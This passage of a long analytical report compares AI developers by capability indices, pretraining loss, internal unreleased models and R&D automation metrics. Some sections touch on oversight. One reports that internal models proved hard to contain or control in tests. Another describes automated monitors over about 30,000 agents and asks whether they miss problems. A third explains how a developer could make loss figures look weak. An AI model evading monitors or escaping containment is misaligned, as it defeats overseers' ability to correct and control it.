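| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | August | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
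| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 | August | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August | 155.2 | 153.5–157.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |

Anthropic and OpenAI are too close to rank, and so are the six developers below them, whose scores are all within 2.2 points of each other. Google's position may understate its strength, since Flash is its smaller and cheaper line and the latest Pro model in the data dates from February. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Alibaba scored about as well as SpaceXAI and Meta, which are among the five developers with the most compute. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion before it had a product, scored 150.2 in July 2026, about the same as GPT-5 eleven months earlier.

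SentiSense's *GPT-6 Astra is cheaper than Anthropic's best, not smarter* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since raised the ECI record from 163 to 169. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has reportedly reached 174.

Astra jumped six points on the ECI but did not lead every index. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra level with Fable 5.1 on its own index on 9 September. SentiSense reports Astra five points behind on the same index, but that figure may come from an early or different test. In November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2.

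### Turning points into months

Few readers have a feel for what five points mean, so analysts often convert a gap into time:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained by the frontier per year.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that. At the newer rate, the five-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra equals 4.3 months of progress, compared with ten months at the older rate.

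That overstates Anthropic's lead, because Astra came out about two months before Fable 5.2. The trend alone would add 2.3 points in two months, which leaves a lead of 2.7 points, or about 2.3 months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra may have narrowed the gap further.

The rate may also be out of date. Epoch AI fitted its trend to models released up to June 2026. Extending the line to 9 November gives about 168, with the top of the 90% prediction interval almost exactly at 174. From Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the best score rose 11.5 points, or 27.5 points a year. At that rate, five points correspond to only 2.2 months.

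The scores are uncertain as well. If both had independent errors as large as Fable 5's, the five-point gap could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of between two weeks and eight months. Anthropic was probably ahead in November, but the size of its lead is much less clear.

Leads have also become shorter. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

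### How far behind is China?

Counting back through past models gives a lag without assuming a steady trend. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model and measures the time since the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. By this method, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four months to 14, with the longest coming just before a Chinese model overtook GPT-4 in May 2024.

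The one-point rule makes the result sensitive to small revisions. When Epoch AI published its estimate, the best Chinese model was 1.5 points below o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, so the lag on 1 December 2025 was about 7.5 months. In the September 2026 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 is 0.6 points below o3 and counts as its equal, so the same rule gives a lag of 5.7 months for the same day. OpenAI's o3-pro is just over one point ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2. If that gap had been just under one point, the lag would have been less than four months.

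The 2.7% American lead that Stanford HAI reported for March 2026 is a difference between Arena ratings. Ratings near the top were about 1,500, so the lead was roughly 40 points, and the better model would win about 56% of votes. The percentage has no meaning of its own, because adding 1,000 to every rating would cut it to 1.6% without changing that prediction. In the same month, the best American model was about ten points ahead on the ECI, which Epoch AI's method converts to a lag of about seven months.

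The two measures differ on who was leading. Arena's voters preferred a model from Anthropic in March 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had the highest ECI, 3.6 points above Anthropic's best. The measures also differ on DeepSeek's R1, which briefly matched the best American model in Stanford HAI's comparison but was three points behind o1 on the ECI.

The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months. Because several testers examined GLM-5.2, it shows how much the answer depends on the test:

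| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, as calculated by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | about 7 months |

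(AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government.)

Each set of tests covers a different mix of tasks, and GLM-5.2 was presumably closer to the frontier on some than on others. Calling two scores similar is also a judgement, since GLM-5.2 was slightly below Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI and 1.3 points below GPT-5.2. Because developers release models at intervals, a small difference in score can move the matching date by months.

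None of these results is evidence that China has caught up. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But even the longest lag in the table, seven months, is much shorter than the gap in computing power would suggest.

### The lag of open-weight models

The Chinese and open-weight gaps are almost the same, as Epoch AI points out, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the best American ones are closed. But developers choose whether to release a model's weights, so a weak open-weight model does not mean that its developer is weak. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has an ECI of 140.7, two days before GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150.

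Open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months and 8 points in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The lag in months is counted from when a closed model first reached the open model's level, while the gap in points is measured against the newest closed model, which probably explains the difference. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier but was nine points behind Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the week before.

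In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the open-weight lag at three months and 7 points. The later figure of 8 points does not show that the gap has widened, because the index has changed too much between editions for the two figures to be compared. Epoch AI described 7 points in 2025 as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are only 3 points apart in the September 2026 data.

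The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

AISI estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The lower figure fits GLM-5.2's results on narrow tasks. AISI warns that a shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare, because users can easily bypass the safeguards on a model they run themselves. An average over all skills would be the wrong measure of how long defenders have, whichever institute is right about the cyber lag.

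### What is a point worth?

Lewis objects that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, and this applies to every distance in points. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the formula Epoch AI chose, not from anything it measured.

Under the formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark is equal to a rise from 73% to 88%. On WeirdML, each corresponds to about 12.5 index points. Nobody has shown that these are equal improvements in ability, or that the same curve suits every benchmark. If each benchmark could have its own curve shape, an analyst could stretch parts of the scale and compress others and still fit all the scores.

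New benchmarks add a further problem, because researchers design them to separate the best models of the day. If progress slowed while new benchmarks began to cover narrower ranges of ability, scores could still rise steadily and hide the slowdown. The formula can distinguish this from steady progress only if its assumption about the curve is right. Lewis suspects that a problem of this kind could explain why two measures of progress, the ECI and METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete, in human working time), both began rising faster in 2024.

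When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or grow about sevenfold. The same models therefore show steady progress on the ECI and exponential progress on the time horizon, and the two charts alone can't establish which description is right.

A different curve would change the size of particular gaps but not the broad picture, since Ho and colleagues found that their rankings broadly matched users' experience. But because the size of a gap depends on the curve, scores of 174 for Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra don't show that Fable 5.2 is "3% better".

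### One skill or several?

The ECI also relies on the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true, but made the assumption for simplicity. When they compared actual scores with predicted ones, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. This is weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on images.

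People provide a stronger example. Most find ARC-AGI's puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many models have done better on the science. No single scale can put people above a model on one test and below it on the other. An analyst can allow for this by giving each model several capabilities. With two, the formula becomes

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁*C*₁ + *a*₂*C*₂ − *d*))),

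where *C*₁ might be skill at programming and *C*₂ skill with images, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are how much each counts on a given benchmark, and *d* reflects how hard the benchmark is. One developer could then lead on *C*₁ and another on *C*₂, with neither simply ahead.

Some models have too little data to estimate four separate skills. A model can qualify for the ECI with four informative scores, and many different combinations of skill levels would fit those scores about equally well, so an analyst has to add assumptions to choose between them.

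Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks on the same scale as its general index. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well in other areas. The separate indices are noisier because they use fewer benchmarks, but they are more useful when a decision depends on one skill.

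### Why order and lag are safer than distance

Lewis's objection does not apply to the order of scores, because stretching or squeezing the scale never changes which of two scores is higher. For the same reason, it does not apply to a lag found by matching a model to an earlier one. If an analyst replaced every ECI score *C* with 2^(*C*/5), which doubles every 5 points as the time horizon roughly did, the gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra would change from five points to a factor of two. But Gemini 3 Pro would still be the first closed model to have passed GLM-5.2's level, and the lag would still be seven months.

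Dividing a score gap by the yearly gain assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. Matching models avoids this assumption, so it is the better method where possible, and the trend is suitable only for rough estimates. Matching does not remove errors in the scores or the choice of tests, so a range such as "four to seven months" usually reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure of 5.3 months.

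Matching also works only for followers. The length of a current lead can't be measured until a competitor catches up, so in 2023 nobody could have measured how long China would take to pass GPT-4.

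## Measuring models that have not been released

Benchmark indices can rank only models that outsiders can test. In 2026 developers released some models late, some only to selected customers and some not at all.

In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees doubted that the companies could safely release the strongest of them. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, public rankings would no longer include the most capable models.

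Governments also affect which models the public can use. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

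Some customers also get more access than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos. A test of Fable's hacking ability may therefore understate what Anthropic and its approved customers can do.

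### How release dates can reverse the order

Suppose that laboratories A and B each train a model that scores 165 on a capability index.

| Laboratory | Finishes training | Releases the model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 April | 1 May | 1 month |
| B | 1 February | 1 August | 6 months |

By release date, A reached 165 three months before B. By training date, B was two months ahead. If the laboratories finish training at times *T*_A and *T*_B and then wait *d*_A and *d*_B before release, A appears to be ahead whenever

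*d*_B − *d*_A > *T*_A − *T*_B.

In the example, the delays differ by five months and B finished two months earlier, so A appears to lead by three.

Since GPT-4, no model has topped the ECI for much more than three months, so a three-month difference in how long developers hold finished models before release could reverse most leads. It could also distort estimates of how far behind China is. If American developers typically held their models three months longer than Chinese developers did, a seven-month lag between releases would be a ten-month lag between finished models.

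Training dates only partly solve the problem, because a developer may keep refining a model until its release. But pre-training ends at a fairly definite point, and developers have begun to publish a measure they can take then.

### What pretraining loss measures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published a chart of the company's pretraining loss that included an unreleased model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. He wants developers to agree limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only once they are better able to understand and monitor their models.

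During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

where *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If a model always gave the right token a probability of 50%, its loss would be 0.69. Perplexity is e^*L*, which in this case is 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

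OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra 0.761 and the unreleased model 0.732, according to 机器之心. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from about 40% for GPT-4o to 48% for the unreleased model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the unreleased model is a little over two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

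Loss is a useful measure for unreleased models because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It also summarises broad ability in one number and does not saturate as quickly as most benchmarks.

### Why one laboratory's loss cannot be compared with another's

Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December with its own loss curve, in the article by Kaplan that also disclosed how little compute most Claude models had taken to train. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in 2023, and Anthropic's latest internal model has a loss of 0.225. These values are far below OpenAI's, but they don't show that Anthropic's models are better predictors. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves.

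A model's loss per token depends partly on how it splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. The choice of page also matters, since repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel.

Even OpenAI's own curve may have this problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that the figures may not correct for the new way of splitting text introduced with GPT-4o. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden acceleration is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its held-out dataset is small.

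A common dataset would remove much of the difficulty. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could build one fairly easily. The third party would have to divide total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and keep the dataset secret so that nobody could train on it.

### Why loss misses reinforcement learning

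Loss describes a model as it was before reinforcement learning. For a reasoning model, that leaves out much of what makes it good. Kaplan's strongest evidence comes from setting OpenAI's published losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, known as AECI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
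| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a lower bound on its capability but no upper bound, which seems right. GPT-4.5's lower loss made it better than GPT-4o, which was also an ordinary chat model, but a developer can improve either one a great deal with reinforcement learning.

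A ranking by loss would also have missed most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Since early 2026, by contrast, loss has improved much faster than the ECI, so there is no stable rate for converting between them.

### Anthropic's three internal models

Kaplan's article also gave scores for three models that Anthropic has not released. 机器之心 lists them with the public ones:

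| Model | Date in 2026 | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The 机器之心 text dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic released it on 9 November, according to its announcement. The internal model from September was already better than Fable 5.2, and the latest internal model is 6.9 points ahead of it. Anthropic's released models gained 9.5 points in the five months from June to November, so 6.9 points is about three and a half months of progress at that pace.

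The August model had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. This may be because it was an early version of Fable 5.2 and Anthropic spent the autumn on reinforcement learning.

These figures show how a public ranking could have been wrong in September 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports Epoch AI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. (Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as it adds data, which may be why SentiSense had 169 for Astra.) That month Anthropic had an internal model 7.2 points better than Fable 5.1. If a point is worth about the same on both indices, that model would have scored about 171, five points ahead of Astra. But OpenAI presumably had better models in development too, so nobody outside the two companies can say which was ahead.

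### How much of the research AI does

A developer's unreleased models also matter because its researchers use them to build the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed three measures of this process in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and published its own figures for each.

The R&D Automation Index grades Anthropic's AI research work by how much of it Claude does. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026) reports that in August Claude led 26% of the work, at least collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of it fully autonomously. An AI model does the grading, so outsiders would need to check its judgements as well as the totals, perhaps with another company's model.

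Supervision can also be measured. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform. Automated monitors covered all agent actions and blocked 0.002% of them, while people reviewed about 50 cases a week. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss problems, so an independent team would have to test how many known faults the monitors catch.

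The third measure is how a developer divides its compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety research received 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A single week is a small sample, though, and one large training run could change the proportions.

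These measures show how Anthropic works but cannot yet be used to rank it against other developers. Google DeepMind has disclosed a similar measure. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The other 12% is not comparable with Anthropic's 26%, because Google counted code changes and Anthropic graded research work of all kinds.

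Google also has an internal capability index, which it said had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Six weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if the effect is recent. But Google's index can only compare its own models with each other, unless outsiders can also run it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

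### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside look at a developer's internal progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on internal models' benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

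METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate on AECI was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could still describe 2026 as one jump in April followed by ordinary progress, but that internal models make this description hard to maintain.

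When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from the low starting point.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts it below half, using a model in which

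progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI doubles the labour a laboratory can apply to research, and the laboratory doubles its research compute to keep up, progress doubles. The extra labour alone would have raised progress by only 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), so AI by itself accounts for a little under half of the gain. On this view, outside estimates of compute are still a good guide to which laboratories will speed up. On METR's view, it matters more which laboratory has the best internal model, and outsiders know much less about that.

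Readers cannot settle this from METR's report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

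### What outsiders can trust

The redactions matter more because a company's public summary does not always match its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the effect of AI on the company's research at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the effect was plausibly higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Both versions are defensible readings of the same data, but the public one would have left a reader more confident that the figure was below two.

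Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. She works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

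Outsiders can partly check scores for unreleased models without access to them. Anthropic's AECI scores for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 are 5 to 11 points higher than Epoch AI's. This may be partly because Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal configuration but tests OpenAI's models as the public gets them. Its scores for unreleased models are therefore probably too high by Epoch AI's standard, and Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra on AECI (179.4 to 176.4) could come from the difference in configuration alone. The gap between two Claude models is more reliable than either model's score.

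It also helps to consider what a company would gain from an error. A developer benefits from looking strong before a stock-market listing, but would benefit from looking weak under a limit on loss. Kaplan argues that looking weak would be easy, since a developer could change the last stage of pre-training to worsen the loss without harming the finished product. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Making a model look weak on a capability index is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie.

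Auditors could catch much of this by reading training code and logs. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job with its chip-hours, owner and purpose, publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and let an auditor verify it. They worry most about companies using outside compute and mislabelling work that improves capabilities, and estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be a good result for the total, but the error is as large as the whole share Anthropic reported for safety research.

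Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding independent evaluators. Anthropic plans to take them from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk teams'. Embedded evaluators could test internal models directly instead of relying on the company's scores. This kind of access has already improved what the public knows. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because a staff survey was too small and too loosely framed. But METR's later experience suggests that evaluators may see a great deal and be able to publish little of it.

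Government testing may miss models that a company keeps for its own researchers. Under a framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026, American agencies can get access to top models up to 30 days before release, but the framework is voluntary and tied to planned releases. The results may not reach the public either. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding details in early November.

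CSET's *When AI Builds AI* observes that evidence about automated AI research currently depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. A single group of evaluators with access to several laboratories could improve this evidence by running the same tests on each laboratory's strongest internal model and publishing only the ranking and the date. Competitors would learn almost nothing about how the models were built.

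## Forecasting which organisations will shape advanced AI

Forecasters can check an answer to "Which developer will have the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in twelve months?" by looking up the result. This question is much narrower than "Which organisations will shape advanced AI?", which is too vague for anyone to check the answer later.

Even the narrower question needs precise terms. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, wrote a question about Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro that specifies the index, the model settings and a deadline of 60 days after release. A question should also specify which edition of the index counts, because Epoch AI re-estimates its scores when it adds data, and this can change which model led at a past date. In the edition that Epoch AI compiled around the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the mid-2026 edition GPT-5.2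 led by 153.8 to 153.4, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* now puts that model ahead by 155 to 153.

A good forecast gives each developer a probability instead of just naming a winner. The Brier score measures how far off the probabilities were:

*B* = Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the forecast gives developer *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 for the winner and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gives the wrong developer a probability of 1 scores 2.

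A company count cannot forecast which organisations will shape advanced AI because it gives every company the same weight. Britain's 5,862 AI companies, for example, would all rank equally. Comparing counts across countries ranks the countries but does not identify a developer.

### A back-test on five developers

Developers can be ranked by compute, model counts and staff movements, so a back-test can check how well the 2025 figures would have forecast capability in 2026. Only the five American developers that Epoch AI tracks have comparable figures. The table gives each developer's rank, with the underlying figure in brackets.

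| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100e) | Notable models, 2025 | Staff arrivals per departure, 2025 | ECI, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 (1.74 million) | 1 (19) | 2 (5.7) | 2 (161.7) |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (1.58 million) | 2 (12) | – | 3 (157.1) |
| Anthropic | 3 (1.19 million) | 3 (7) | 1 (22) | 1 (162.5) |
| Meta | 4 (1.00 million) | 5 (3) | 3 (3) | 5 (155.2) |
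| SpaceXAI | 5 (0.62 million) | 4 (5) | – | 4 (156.2) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For each developer, *d* is the difference between its two ranks, and *n* is the number of developers. The result is 1 if the two rankings match and −1 if one reverses the other. With five developers, *n*(*n*² − 1) is 5 × 24 = 120.

For compute, the rank differences, in table order, are −1, −1, 2, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 8, so *ρ* = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. For notable models, the differences are −1, −1, 2, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so *ρ* = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

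Both measures would have pointed to OpenAI as the leader, although Anthropic came out slightly ahead. Staff movements would have pointed to Anthropic, and they put the three developers with 2025 figures in the right order. But a random guess would order three developers correctly one time in six. Adding Google DeepMind's ratio of about 2 would lower the correlation to 0.8. That ratio comes from the third quarter of 2026, after the forecast would have been made.

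A forecaster could also have assumed that nothing would change. At the end of 2025 the order on the ECI was Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Meta presumably came last, as it did on model quality in FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, which called Meta's Llama 4 models "a bust". That order has a correlation of 0.6 with the September ranking, or 0.7 if OpenAI goes first, as in later editions of the index. So neither compute nor model counts predicted the September ranking better than last year's scores did.

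### How little five ranks can prove

Five developers can be ranked in 120 different orders. Of these, 21 would match the September ranking at least as well as compute did, and 14 at least as well as model counts did. In a two-sided test, a correlation of 0.9 would not be significant at the usual 5% level, because 10 of the 120 orders (8.3%) are at least that close to a perfect match or a perfect reversal. Only a perfect match would be significant, since just 2 of the 120 orders (1.7%) are a perfect match or a perfect reversal.

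Small differences in score also change the correlations a lot. Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.8 points in September, though the intervals were more than five points wide. If OpenAI had been 0.8 points ahead instead, the correlation would have been 0.8 for compute and 0.9 for notable models.

The choice of index matters more. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the five developers in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI and Google. The 2025 figures correlate only weakly with that order, at 0.2 for compute and 0.1 for notable models. Google was seventh overall, also behind the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai. Google then released Gemini 4, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed it third by 17 November. With the same 2025 figures, both correlations rise to 0.6 or 0.7, depending on whether Meta or SpaceXAI came fourth.

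The five developers are also an unusual sample, because Epoch AI chose them for being well supplied with compute. Adding smaller companies could raise the correlation without making the forecast any better at telling Anthropic from OpenAI. If the list also included five small companies that ranked sixth to tenth on both compute and capability, the squared rank differences would still add up to 8, but the correlation across all ten companies would be 1 − 48/990, or 0.95.

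Nobody could have made this forecast at the time, either, because Epoch AI did not publish its estimates of end-of-2025 compute until 9 September 2026, eight days after the date of the capability scores being forecast. A forecaster in December 2025 would have needed rougher figures and might have ranked the developers quite differently.

### Chinese developers with little known compute

The back-test leaves out the clearest failure of compute as a predictor. In September 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot ranked third on the ECI, just ahead of Google, and Alibaba ranked above SpaceXAI and Meta. Yet official chip purchases by all Chinese companies totalled about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than Anthropic alone was using.

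Nobody has published compute estimates for Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek that are comparable with those for the American organisations. If each had less compute than SpaceXAI, which seems likely, adding them to the back-test would lower the correlation for compute from 0.6 to about 0.5.

Models with similar capability can also differ widely in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, released in July 2025, and that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10^24 for Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. Grok 4 took about 119 times as much compute and scored 2.4 points higher, equivalent to about two months of progress at the recent rate. Better algorithms can explain only a little of the difference in compute, since a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed amounts to a factor of 1.8 over four months.

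These estimates are rough. The one for Grok 4 is speculative and could be too high by a factor of 31, while the one for Moonshot's model could be too low by a factor of 10, so the two models might have used similar amounts of compute. Estimation error is less likely to explain the gap between an earlier pair of models, because Epoch AI is more confident in both compute estimates. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, scores 139.3 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and SpaceXAI's Grok 3, from the following month, scores 138.7 with about 3.5 × 10^26.

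Chinese developers may have rented chips abroad, learned from other developers' models or tuned their own for the benchmarks. In any case, a forecaster who looked only at known compute would have missed them. But every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American, so a forecaster who always picked an American developer as the leader would have been right.

### Forecasts made in advance

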